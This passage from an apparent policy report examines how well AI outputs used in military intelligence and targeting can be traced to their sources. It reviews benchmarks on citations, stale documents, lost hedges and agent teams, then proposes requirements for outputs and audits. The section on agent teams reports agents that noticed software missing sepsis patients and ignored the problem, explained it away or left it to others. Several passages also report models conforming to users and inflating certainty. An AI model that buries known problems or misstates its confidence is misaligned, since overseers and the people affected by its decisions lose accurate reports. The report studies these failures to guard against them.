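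Tools that examine a model's internal activity have not yet solved this problem. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked an AI agent to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour. None of three such tools improved the agent's predictions. The researchers learned the true effects by making the changes and running the model again. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the code's parameters. Each full investigation cost roughly one or two dollars.

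The same method would work on an answer about Building 14 if someone had saved the request and the documents and still had the same model. An investigator could remove the 2012 record, or replace "Confirm that" with a neutral question, and run each version 30 times.

### The 2026 survey of open-source intelligence

Most of these tests used general-knowledge or research questions. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues surveyed 74 studies in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, completed in July 2026. They describe a standard of verified intelligence production, which requires that readers can trace every claim to a source, that stated confidence matches the strength of the evidence, that the report shows where sources disagree, and that an analyst reviews it for errors and deliberately planted material. None of the studies showed a system that fully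 met this standard, and none tested whether people made better decisions with AI-assisted intelligence.

Only one study measured how often an open-source intelligence system produced unsupported content. The system, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a private, curated collection of documents, had a citation accuracy of 96 percent and a hallucination rate of 4 percent, and completed 89 percent of its tasks. Palmieri and colleagues treat this as a result for favourable conditions, and outsiders can't repeat the test without the collection. Onweller and colleagues reported much lower scores, but the difference may be due more to the open web and the different scoring than to the models.

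*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to analysts' daily work because it draws on the cyber-threat reporting of a large technology company. Experts judged the models' narratives on several qualities, including whether they attributed information to sources properly. The models often failed to separate correct from incorrect information, though those tested included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old.

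The survey is better evidence of what researchers have published than of what current AI can do. Most of the studies date from 2023 to 2025, and 14 of the 74 are about unrelated subjects such as quantum computing and surgery. The team selected the studies by expert judgement, and one of the four main case studies is the lead author's own system. Intelligence agencies may also have run better tests in secret. But Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* contains an undated research question from US Air Force intelligence staff about how to verify that a model follows Directive 203 and that its output is traceable to sources. This suggests they had no accepted test when they wrote it.

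### From public text to classified reports

Tests on public text can identify types of error and compare ways of preventing them, but they can't establish the error rate of a system such as Maven. Training data contains a great deal about the people and events in Wikipedia questions and probably nothing about an obscure building in a classified database. Abbas and colleagues cite earlier findings that models recall popular subjects well and rare ones badly. Models may therefore answer from memory less often when the material is classified, although a famous military base could be an exception.

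Judging whether a source supports a claim is likely to be harder with intercepted calls than with web pages, because callers leave out what they both know, while a web page is usually written for strangers. Two competent linguists could disagree about whether "the boys are back in 14" refers to soldiers, and a judge who must answer yes or no cannot record that uncertainty. When reporting is fragmentary, a model must also combine many short items, and the components that Hirsch and colleagues tested made many of their errors when combining documents. Citation scores don't measure whether the model kept each item's caveats.

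There is almost no evidence on languages other than English. Palmieri and colleagues found no study that tested language models on open-source intelligence in other languages at scale. Rao and colleagues included questions in Chinese but checked only whether the links worked. Even a good test of whether sources support an answer will miss a translation error if it compares an English answer with an English translation. The Israeli system that mistranslated an Arabic word for "payment" could have produced a summary with a perfect citation score. To catch the mistake, the tester would need someone who understands the dialect to check the original recording.

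Agencies could run these tests on their own material. Cleared staff could change values in a copy of a classified document store, count how often the model ignored the change, and have linguists judge a sample of citations against the originals. Agencies could then publish the error rates without releasing the documents.

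## Tests of whether models keep disagreement and uncertainty

Most citation tests don't check whether an answer omits sources that contradict it, so an answer about Building 14 can score well even if it leaves out the 2019 note describing the building as a school. Other tests measure whether models report the contradictions and doubts in their sources.

### How a contradicting note disappears

The search may never return the note. If it does, the model may instead follow several older documents that all repeat the 2012 record. The note may also appear in one summary but not the next. The summary may express the doubt only as a hedge, such as "probably a barracks", and a later rewrite may delete "probably".

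These losses compound. If a caveat has to pass through five summaries and each keeps it with probability 0.9, it reaches the reader with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. To raise that to 0.9, each summary would have to keep the caveat about 98 percent of the time. This calculation assumes the same risk at every summary, but in practice a vague caveat may disappear in the first summary, while one in the first line may survive all five.

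Searches often miss documents that take several steps to find. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) reports on methods that search repeatedly and use each result to plan the next query. On questions that needed three steps, these methods found all the necessary passages only 19 to 41 percent of the time. Finding the 2019 note takes two steps, because the software must first look up the building's coordinates and then search for documents that mention them.

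### Copies of one report

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested whether models treat copies of a report as independent evidence. They gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had no knowledge to check them against. Each claim came with either one news report or three identical reports from different invented outlets. In some trials they added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

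| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The increase in acceptance from one report to three was statistically significant only for the two smaller models, Llama and phi4. Gemini Flash accepted almost every claim after a single report. Gemini Pro accepted only 1 percent of the claims when a table listed the original source of each report, even without instructions for using the table. All four models are small or old, but the Pro result suggests that a capable model can use provenance if the software supplies it.

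The software then has to detect the copies. A program that compared wording matched 92 percent of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the versions that language models had reworded. If ten assessments restate the 2012 record in different words, such a program would probably count them as ten sources. Identifiers that lead back to the original record would be more reliable.

Rewording can also make repetition more persuasive. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers to contested questions. Paraphrases of a single document reversed 70 to 77 percent of the answers, depending on the model, while distinct documents reversed 63 to 68 percent. Documents near the start of the prompt had more influence than later ones, so the 2019 note might influence the answer less simply because the search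 listed it last.

A model may not reliably identify which documents influenced its answer. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document's removal would most change its answer, then removed the documents one at a time to check. The model identified the correct document for 26 percent of 200 questions.

### Documents that have gone out of date

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) uses 317 cases in which official sources had reversed earlier positions in medicine, law, software or platform policy. The researchers first asked a model about each case without documents. If it answered correctly, they asked again and supplied the outdated guidance. The outdated guidance overturned 30 percent of a Llama model's correct answers and 37 percent of a Qwen model's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66 and 75 percent.

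GPT-5.5, a newer model, did no better in a separate stress test, where a single outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers the model had got right. Those models had correct knowledge from training that could have counted against the document, but a model asked about Building 14 would probably lack such knowledge.

Showing the models the date of a question had little effect on their answers. In 50 cases, the old document stayed the same and only the question's date changed, so that the guidance was current in one version and obsolete in the other. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in at least 47. Smaller models improved less.

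For Building 14, printing "2012" beside the record would therefore probably help less than a warning that a 2019 note contradicts it. But somebody has to identify the contradiction first, and at Minab nobody had connected the analyst's note to the target database. Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking newer documents higher, which reduced the failures by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate.

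### Sources that disagree

Retrieving the newer document as well doesn't fully solve the problem. *Can Structural Cues Save LLMs?* (2026) cites a finding that outdated material makes models' answers significantly worse even when the correct answer is also in the prompt.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure whether an answer acknowledges such a conflict. They split it into separate claims, compare every claim with every document, and calculate:

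Conflict score = claims that one document supports and another contradicts ÷ all claims

A lower score is better. "Building 14 is a barracks" counts as a conflicting claim because the 2012 record supports it and the 2019 note contradicts it. "The 2012 record lists a barracks, but a 2019 note describes a school" does not count because each document supports part of the claim, and partial support counts as support.

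The researchers gave three models 100 contested questions along with web pages on both sides. About half of the claims in the answers ignored a contradiction: 51 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini, 53 percent for GPT-5.4 Nano and 54 percent for Qwen3-32B. The most strongly worded request for balance lowered the share by less than two percentage points for the two GPT models and raised it by about two for Qwen3-32B. Many of the questions were matters of opinion, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. Models may do better when sources directly conflict over a building's use, and larger models may also do better.

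### Limits and hedges that summaries remove

A summary can state a finding more broadly than the original text does. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. It looked for three changes: dropping a quantity, so that "most of the patients" becomes "patients"; moving a result from the past to the present tense; and turning a finding into a recommendation. The change of tense is especially dangerous in a target folder, where "soldiers slept in Building 14" could become "soldiers sleep in Building 14".

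Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these broad conclusions, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries. When the researchers told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. All ten models are now old, and not all of them had this problem. Summaries by the three Claude models tested on abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals.

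Newer models still change how certain a statement sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 Mini then judged which version sounded more certain, and it agreed with the consensus of human judges better than the average human judge did. Five models asked to rewrite scientific findings as news changed the level of certainty in 44 to 75 percent of cases. News reports by people on the same findings changed it in 24 percent, though the comparison was not controlled.

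Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Larger models were only somewhat less likely to change it. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56 percent of the news rewrites and 27 percent of the paraphrased radiology sentences, and GPT-5.4 changed 46 and 19 percent. Instructions to preserve the meaning and certainty and add nothing unsupported reduced the average share of news rewrites with changed certainty from 64 to 42 percent. When the five models worked on complete radiology reports, they changed the certainty of only 2 to 5 percent of sentences, but the researchers had validated that measurement less thoroughly.

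The two studies also had different results with a common technical remedy, setting the models to produce the least random text. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions at that setting, while Belem and colleagues found more distorted certainty. One study measured the scope of claims and the other their certainty, so an agency would need to test both before choosing a setting.

Summarizing may remove expressions of doubt more easily from speech than from written reports. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that summaries removed more conversational hedges than they added formal ones. If an intercepted caller says "I think they're back, maybe", the summary could read "the caller reported their return".

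### Summaries of summaries

Belem and colleagues also had models rewrite their own output repeatedly. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20 percent of the radiology sentences after one rewrite and 40 percent after five. The total would have reached 67 percent if each rewrite had affected a fifth of the remaining sentences, so the later rewrites had less effect, on average, than the first. With scientific findings, almost all the change came in the first rewrite. Output deteriorates faster in other tasks, and *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) cites work in which accuracy collapsed within five stages of delegation.

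Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, examined where the information is lost, using 56 small games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its full history. In the other, eight agents played one round each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models learned less in the chain of agents, and the notes lost 19 to 48 percent of what a model gained from its history.

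Most of the loss occurred because the writers based each note on the previous one. When they could read the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the games where it was greatest. The share of the rules in GPT-6.1 Sol's notes rose from 24 to 47 percent. Telling the writers to record their evidence or keep a structured ledger changed little.

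When a report is first summarised, no one can know which details will matter later. A new playground is a trivial detail in a report on construction at a military base, but it becomes vital if someone proposes bombing the building beside it. The next summary can still include the playground if it is written from the original reports.

Keeping the originals also makes errors easier to correct. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) planted a wrong subtotal in a chain of calculations and had the model pass on either the running total or the individual purchases. Without the planted error, the same chains produced none. The paper therefore attributes the error's spread to discarding the purchases, which later steps needed to recalculate the total.

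### The user's opinion and the model's confidence

Naphade cites 2023 research in which models conformed to users' mistaken views and second-guessed correct answers when users expressed doubt. Those models are long out of date, but in Young's 2026 tests a remark about the user's preference still changed some answers. An agency could test for this by asking a model to confirm that a building is a barracks and then, with the same documents, that it is a school. If the model confirms both, its answers are little evidence of what the building is.

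Researchers test a model's stated confidence by comparing it with the model's accuracy. Of every 100 statements a model calls "very likely" on the scale in Directive 203, between 80 and 95 should turn out to be true. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94 percent regardless of the quality of their explanations. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites later work showing that hedging words do not reliably reflect a model's underlying certainty.

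A model's confidence can also rise without new evidence. When Metales and colleagues let phi4 answer "unsure", it did so for 68 percent of the false claims when given one report, but only 4 percent when given three copies of the same report. A reader who saw only the final answer would take the model's increased certainty as a sign of stronger evidence.

### Rival explanations

A contradicting note is easier to keep when the analysis includes an explanation that fits it. Intelligence analysts use a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which they compare each piece of evidence with every explanation and pay most attention to evidence that doesn't fit. For Building 14 the comparison might look like this:

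| Evidence | Barracks throughout | School throughout | Barracks that became a school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 record: barracks | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
| 2019 note: school | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Intercept: "the boys are back in 14" | Fits | Fits | Fits |

Only the third explanation fits all the evidence, and the intercept does not help to choose among the explanations. A model that considered only the first would probably treat the note as a mistake.

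In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 15 models propose such explanations. They removed the conclusions from 988 documents, including accident investigations, company filings and research papers, and asked the models what was worth investigating. Another model compared the proposals in pairs, and its rankings closely matched those of human experts. Proposals from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked above the explanations drawn from the original documents. On accident investigations, the task most like an inquiry into a strike, only Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals clearly did so. The documents may omit explanations that their writers considered and rejected, so the models did not necessarily outperform the investigators.

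The researchers then let the models use 12 techniques from intelligence analysis, including analysis of competing hypotheses. Kimi K2.5's score rose by 88 points and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by nearly 60, on a scale where the best and worst models were more than 360 points apart. In several of the logs that the researchers inspected, the model's working contained several plausible explanations, but its answer included only a narrow selection of them. If that happened with Building 14, "barracks that became a school" could appear in the working but not in the answer, and an investigator could recover it only if the system had saved the working.

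In Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty's *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026), models and people had different strengths. The researchers gave GPT-4 ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot and compared its work with an earlier analysis by untrained online workers:

| | Key facts found | Of these, complete | Hypotheses found, out of 15 | Of these, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 17 | 17 | 4 | 4 |
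| GPT-4, whole task at once | 6 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

GPT-4 proposed more explanations but recorded less of the evidence for them. One analysis reduced a description of cheques drawn on a particular person's bank account to the statement that two people had "financial ties". This is accurate, but a reader would no longer know which account to examine. The study is small and the model is very old. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) also reports superficial reasoning by GPT-4 and other models of that period on intelligence training exercises. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison between current models and trained analysts.

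### Teams of agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents, each with its own instructions and conversation. One might translate intercepts while another searches the database and a third drafts the target folder. A contradiction can then get lost because each agent leaves it for another to handle.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, they built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of cases and a cost limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose a compromise. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents than for software built by one such agent. The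 gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but 5 or less for the two weakest models.

On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Tests of a model alone, or of a team on one task, are therefore a poor guide to how a team will perform on another task.

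The researchers had a model read the agents' transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When an agent in a team noticed the problem, it was more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted repairs accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but much less of the gap on the news task.

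Neither having the agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most effective remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole system and authorized to change any part of it. The study tested only Claude models on tasks that did not involve intelligence, but its transcripts show the kind of evidence an investigator would need after a team of agents makes an error. Only the messages and files passed between the agents would show whether the search agent had missed the 2019 note or the drafting agent had left it out.

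### Advice in a simulated crisis

Crisis simulations bear on traceability because they show how much a model's advice can vary between runs and with the wording of the question. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth asked five models for free-form advice instead of having them choose from a fixed list of actions. Answers to the same question sometimes recommended very different courses of action. For most of the models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the randomness in how the models generate text did.

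The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. If they are not, a commander who receives one recommendation cannot tell whether another run would have produced a milder one. Asking for a list of options would help only if the less forceful ones stay on it. Zhong and colleagues studied explanations, not military options, but the narrowing they observed could also remove a diplomatic protest from a list that still includes an air strike.

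## What an output should carry before it informs a strike or an escalation

A language model's answer can leave out a contradicting note, a date or a hedge without showing that anything is missing, so anyone who has to act on the answer needs certain information with it every time. American rules already require some of this information in finished intelligence reports, but mostly not in an answer on an officer's screen. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the American Special Competitive Studies Project and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that language models' outputs must meet the same standards, which are set out in Directive 203 on analysis and Directive 206 on sourcing.

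### Nine requirements

The words in brackets show whether a requirement comes from an existing rule, a published proposal or an inference from the evidence on failed strikes and tested models.

1. Every factual claim has a source (existing rule). ODNI's Directive 206 already requires citations in covered reports, and the text must explain any source whose relevance would not be clear to someone who opened it. McMahon proposes that AI tools also put quotation marks around any words they take directly from a record. Software could then compare the quotation with the record automatically.

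2. The output gives the date of the information as well as the date of the document (existing rule, with an inference). Directive 206 asks for both only when they differ significantly. For a possible target, the output should always give both, and it should admit when nobody knows the date of observation. The date of a database export must not fill the gap.

3. Observation stays apart from inference (existing rule). Directive 203 requires this of analysts, and McMahon illustrates it with a report on a suspected spy. The tool should first list what the surveillance team saw: the suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. It may then suggest that the suspect was trying to detect surveillance, provided it cites a source on what such behaviour looks like. If a later report shows that somebody else was driving, the reader can tell which sentence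 to discard.

4. Contradicting evidence appears beside the conclusion, with its author and date (existing rule in part, otherwise inference). Directive 203 tells analysts to acknowledge significant contrary information but lets them decide where. At Minab the contrary note was in a separate tool, where it did no good. McMahon would also have the output explain why an alternative is less persuasive. The reader can then see whether the reason is a better observation or merely a more official-looking document.

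5. A dissent keeps its original wording (inference). Directive 203 requires analysts to tell readers about significant differences between agencies, but a paraphrase is enough. In the Iraq case, doubts about Curveball became weaker each time an official summarised them. A quotation of two or three lines would have kept them intact.

6. Copies of one report count as one source (inference). Directive 206 directs analysts to the most original usable source, but it has no rule on how to count sources. The output should group documents by origin and give the number of origins. If the origin of a document is unknown, the output should not present it as independent confirmation.

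7. A record identifies the model, its version, the request and the documents it received (existing rule in part, plus a published proposal). Standard 206-01 covers the tool itself. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief in May 2026 proposes adding the data inputs, a traceable prompt and the reasons for choosing the model. The full list of search results belongs in the log, with a link from the answer, because Directive 206 does not let analysts add references merely to show how widely they searched.

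8. The output has an expiry date (inference). Directive 206 uses a judgement's period of validity only to decide how long agencies must keep the sources. Directive 203 asks analysts to name developments that would change a judgement. Such a development, for example a new image, could end an output's validity early. So could the withdrawal of a source. ODNI lists a 2020 policy on revised or recalled intelligence products, and a sentence that someone has pasted into a target folder needs similar treatment.

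9. The model draws no conclusion when it has no adequate source (published proposal). DeLaCerda (2024), in *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing*, recommends that authors leave out generated material that they cannot confirm from an outside source. The refusal has to be narrow, because Directive 203 also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. A model with two conflicting records can still report both and say which explanation fits them best.

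### The Building 14 answer rewritten

The original answer was "Building 14 is a barracks." Suppose that the 2019 note reads "In use as a school" and that two later assessments repeat the 2012 record. An answer that meets the requirements might look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The current use of Building 14 is unresolved. These sources do not justify calling it a barracks. |
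| Evidence for a barracks | A 2012 database record lists a barracks but gives no date of observation. Two later assessments repeat the record and add nothing new. |
| Evidence for a school | An analyst's note from 2019 gives the same map coordinates and reads: "In use as a school." Open the note to see its author and office. |
| Ambiguous evidence | In a recent intercept, a caller says "the boys are back in 14". The caller could mean pupils or soldiers. |
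| Inference | A barracks that had become a school by 2019 would fit all the evidence. |
| Gaps | The search found no image from the past year. It did not cover public maps or school websites. |
| Next steps | Obtain a recent image. Ask a linguist to listen to the recording. |
| Valid until | Seven days from now, or until new information about the site arrives. |
| Record | Open the log entry for the model, version, exact request and all search results. |

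The officer can read this in about a minute. With the original answer, they could only accept the sentence or start the research again, but now they can order an image or call the person who wrote the 2019 note. They can also see both meanings of the intercept, so it no longer looks like confirmation.

The format would still help if the search missed the 2019 note. The answer would then cite only the old record, its copies and the intercept, but it would show that nobody knows when the building was last observed and that the search did not cover public maps. A validation board could reasonably withhold approval on those grounds alone.

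A better answer does not stop a commander who is determined to go ahead, as the bypassed warnings at Minab showed. The software should therefore keep an expired or unresolved entry off the strike list until a named person overrides the block and records a reason.

### Duties of the model, the software and the person

Ordinary software, rather than the model, should handle any part of an output that it can copy or check, because models sometimes cite the wrong passage or make a statement sound more certain than its source.

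| Who or what | Duties |
|---|---|
| Model | Separate observation from inference, keep hedges, offer other explanations, and decline to conclude without an adequate source |
| Surrounding software | Copy dates and dissents from the originals, check quotations, group copies by origin, enforce expiry dates and save the record |
| Person | Decide whether the sources are adequate, open those on which the decision depends, answer dissents and take responsibility for the judgement |

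Much of what the software has to do is familiar. ODNI already has a technical specification for capturing source citations, partly so that collectors can analyse how others use their information. The same citations could help an agency find every output that relies on a source it has withdrawn.

Several proposals leave the judgement with a person. McMahon's suggested addition to Directive 203 would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own judgement and to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion for Britain in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study from the Alan Turing Institute's security centre. The study makes analysts responsible for evaluating the error rates of the AI methods behind their assessments and allowing for the methods' limitations.

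That responsibility means little if the analyst doesn't know that AI was involved. McMahon points out that this can happen because agencies use AI to process and organise information long before an analyst sees it. If a model translated the intercept about Building 14, the software has to label the translation as the model's and keep the label attached when someone copies the text.

A July 2026 article in The Cipher Brief proposes that analysts also record their judgements about a source's reliability and weight as structured data when they form them, so that reviewers can later compare the judgements with what happened. An officer who gave the 2012 record heavy weight could not claim after a strike to have doubted it.

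### Stricter demands for graver decisions

An output used to prepare for a routine meeting does not need to carry everything that one informing a strike does. SCSP recommends graduated risk thresholds and requirements for explanation. Standard 206-01 already varies its sourcing requirements by type of product, but the consequences of how an output is used are a better guide, because a background summary from January can end up in a target folder in March. The software should then require everything needed for the more serious use before it accepts the text.

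The following scale is an inference that combines the published proposals with the evidence from Iraq and Minab:

| Use | What the output needs | What must happen before anyone acts |
|---|---|---|
| Background summary | Sources, dates, known contradictions and a link to the record | Readers can open the sources, and staff check a sample |
| Assessment for a senior official | All nine requirements, with technical detail in an annex | An analyst adopts the judgement and can defend it without the model |
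| Strike nomination | All nine, plus a separate search for signs that the law protects the place | A person opens the key sources and obtains a recent observation that does not depend on the nomination |
| Advice in a nuclear crisis | All nine for each factual premise, plus the results of repeated runs and reworded questions | Officials confirm the facts through people and sources outside the AI system |

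The requirements for a strike nomination draw on the April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC made 16 recommendations on AI that supports military decisions. It wants users to be able to challenge an output and see how current the underlying data are. It also holds that nobody should use an AI output as the sole basis for a legal assessment, and that users must compare it with all other intelligence reasonably available. Asking a second model to read the same 2012 record does not meet the requirement to compare.

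SCSP proposes that agencies using AI for high-risk assessments archive the training data and settings so that others can test whether a decision is repeatable. An agency that uses a commercial model usually cannot archive the model's training data, because the developer keeps it secret. The agency can still save the settings and insist on keeping access to the exact version of the model.

The ICRC would exclude AI decision support from nuclear command-and-control systems. That limit is sensible, but a model outside those systems could still influence a nuclear decision, for example by summarising reports for an adviser who is about to brief a president. The requirements for sources and dissents have to apply to that summary too.

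Hughes and colleagues tested how senior British officials respond to intelligence from AI in a simulated scenario. The officials trusted AI more to identify events than to determine their causes. They considered its findings a reason to investigate but not enough on their own for high-stakes action, and they wanted corroboration from sources they could interpret.

The distinction between events and causes is especially important in a nuclear crisis. If missile launchers leave their base, an output can cite a satellite image for the movement, but the image does not show whether the other side is preparing an attack, holding an exercise or protecting the launchers from attack. The output should therefore list any statement about intentions under inference, with the rival explanations beside it. A recommendation, such as raising the alert level, has no factual source. In the crisis simulations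 described earlier, models' advice varied between runs and with the wording of the question, so officials should see that variation before giving weight to any single recommendation.

### Speed

Checking takes time, and SCSP warns that agencies that adopt AI too slowly will lose ground to foreign rivals. It also suggests that authors could use AI to check their own sourcing, which would reduce the need for several layers of management review. The Cipher Brief's article on tradecraft acknowledges a tension between delivering analysis on time and making it rigorous.

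Checking sources would probably take little time compared with what AI is supposed to save. According to Palantir's chief technology officer, planning 1,000 strikes now takes four hours of work instead of about 4,000. Spending ten minutes checking the sources for each strike would add about 167 hours. Seventeen people could do this in a ten-hour day, and the military would keep about 96 percent of the claimed saving. Some targets would take much longer, but those are the ones that most need checking.

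The ICRC recommends keeping what soldiers call tactical patience, which can mean slowing down at certain points to leave time for deliberation. Officers cannot always wait, but when a target allows the least time, the observation behind it is often the easiest to date. If a drone is watching a missile launcher, the observation is minutes old. A fixed building listed in the database from a 2012 record will usually still be there tomorrow, so staff have time to check the record. Before an urgent strike, staff could reasonably postpone formatting endnotes, as Directive 206 allows for urgent reports, but not recording the date of observation or searching for contrary evidence.

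Patterns that AI finds but no person can verify are a harder case. SCSP describes a choice between acting on analysis that people can't check and missing something important. It suggests treating the AI as a source with a track record, checking randomly selected inputs by hand, and seeking corroboration elsewhere. Such a pattern can justify sending a drone to look at a building but shouldn't justify a strike on it, because the AI's good average record does not show that this particular pattern is right.

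### Overloaded readers

Readers can miss the important line in a long answer. The officials in the British exercise varied widely in technical knowledge, and those who knew more led the conversation while others were left out of parts of it. One participant said of deciding, "I know so little about AI, I just didn't feel confident enough."

Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered approach, with a main assessment that anyone can understand and technical annexes for those who want them. They also suggest short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings. Their interviewees thought that in most cases the final product need only state that AI was involved. One warned that detailed information about a tool could lead decision-makers to give it too much weight.

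The proposal for summarising uncertainty is riskier. Analysts would reduce a model's technical measures to accuracy and historical consistency, then combine the two into one rating that would help determine the assessment's wording on probability. The rating may summarise the model fairly, but it contains no information about the 2019 note. Anything that could reverse the decision has to stay on the first page, though the technical measures can go in an annex.

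DeLaCerda, an Air Force lawyer, proposes another way to reduce the number of notices. Writers would disclose their use of generative AI and cite each piece of generated text, but would not have to cite a tool that only leads them to a separate source they can verify. This is reasonable for the visible text, but the log still needs to record the search, because a search tool that misses the 2019 note can mislead the officer even if it generates no text.

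### Secret sources

A citation can endanger a human source. If only one cook works in a barracks, the descriptor "source with kitchen access" identifies the cook. Directive 206 therefore lets analysts leave out parts of a citation to keep it from being classified higher than the main text, as long as an authorised reader can still find the source. The directive also called for a system that would use readers' electronic credentials to give them access to cited material.

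Agencies can also write for readers with lower clearances. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) covers tearlines, which are versions of a report written at the lowest classification that still protects sensitive sources and methods. A tearline about Building 14 could give the date of the last observation and mention that another source disagrees, without naming either source.

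If the source is too sensitive to show the officer, a cleared reviewer should open it on the officer's behalf and confirm in the record that it supports the claim. If nobody involved in the decision may examine the source, the officer should treat the claim as unverified, which the Iraq estimate did not do with Curveball's claims.

### Trivial dissents

If every doubt appears beside the conclusion, readers will learn to skip the doubts. A model makes this worse because it can produce twenty objections to any statement in seconds. Directive 203 limits the duty to disclose to significant contrary information and significant differences, but someone has to decide what is significant.

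One workable test for where to record a dissent is what would change if it were correct. A doubt about the number of floors in Building 14 probably changes nothing and can stay in the log, unless it affects the estimate of civilian harm. A doubt about the building's use or location belongs on the first page, however weak the evidence for it. This test would have kept the Belgrade officer's doubt about where the arms agency was, which a filter based on the strength of the evidence might have removed.

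When a model raises an objection, it should also have to point to a document, an ambiguity or a specific gap, and the software should keep its objections separate from those of human analysts. Anyone who dismisses a serious dissent should record their name and the reason.

### Paperwork and false assurance

The Cipher Brief's article on tradecraft warns that the existing standards could become a "performative" exercise. Adding fields to the form could make this worse, because a complete form looks like a careful investigation. A reassuring label about testing had a similar effect on cadets in the West Point experiment.

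DeLaCerda's proposed certificate would state that a human has verified the generated text as accurate, without saying what that person compared it with. An officer could honestly sign it for "The database lists Building 14 as a barracks" after opening the 2012 record. A more useful entry would list the documents the officer opened, the date of the newest image and the question that remained unanswered. Such an entry would be harder to complete without checking the sources, though a careless officer could still open a file and not read it.

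Tests of the system can also give false assurance. Hughes and colleagues want a formal accreditation programme for AI used in intelligence, and want each organisation to check separately that the system suits its own problem. The ICRC adds that developers should record the limits of their tests and tell users when a system has been tested only in simulations. Armed forces should also review how people responded to the system's outputs in real operations, and suspend its use when they find problems with its reliability, safety or legal compliance. If such a review found that officers routinely approved nominations marked "unresolved", the military would have good reason to stop using the system for nominations until it had changed the software or the officers' orders.

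## How traceability can be audited

A command can require its software to give sources and dates, but it needs audits to find out whether the software does so and whether the information reaches the people making decisions. Auditors can examine the logs, check a random sample of citations, plant conflicting documents and track what happens to them, or rate the system on a scorecard.

### What goes into the log

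In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe a log that covers a model's whole working life. Their examples are a bank's mortgage chatbot and a hospital's note-writing assistant. After a harmful answer, investigators often have to piece together the model version, its instructions and the approvals from configuration files and email threads. In the proposed design, small programs called emitters report each event as it happens, a store keeps the events in order, and auditors search the store.

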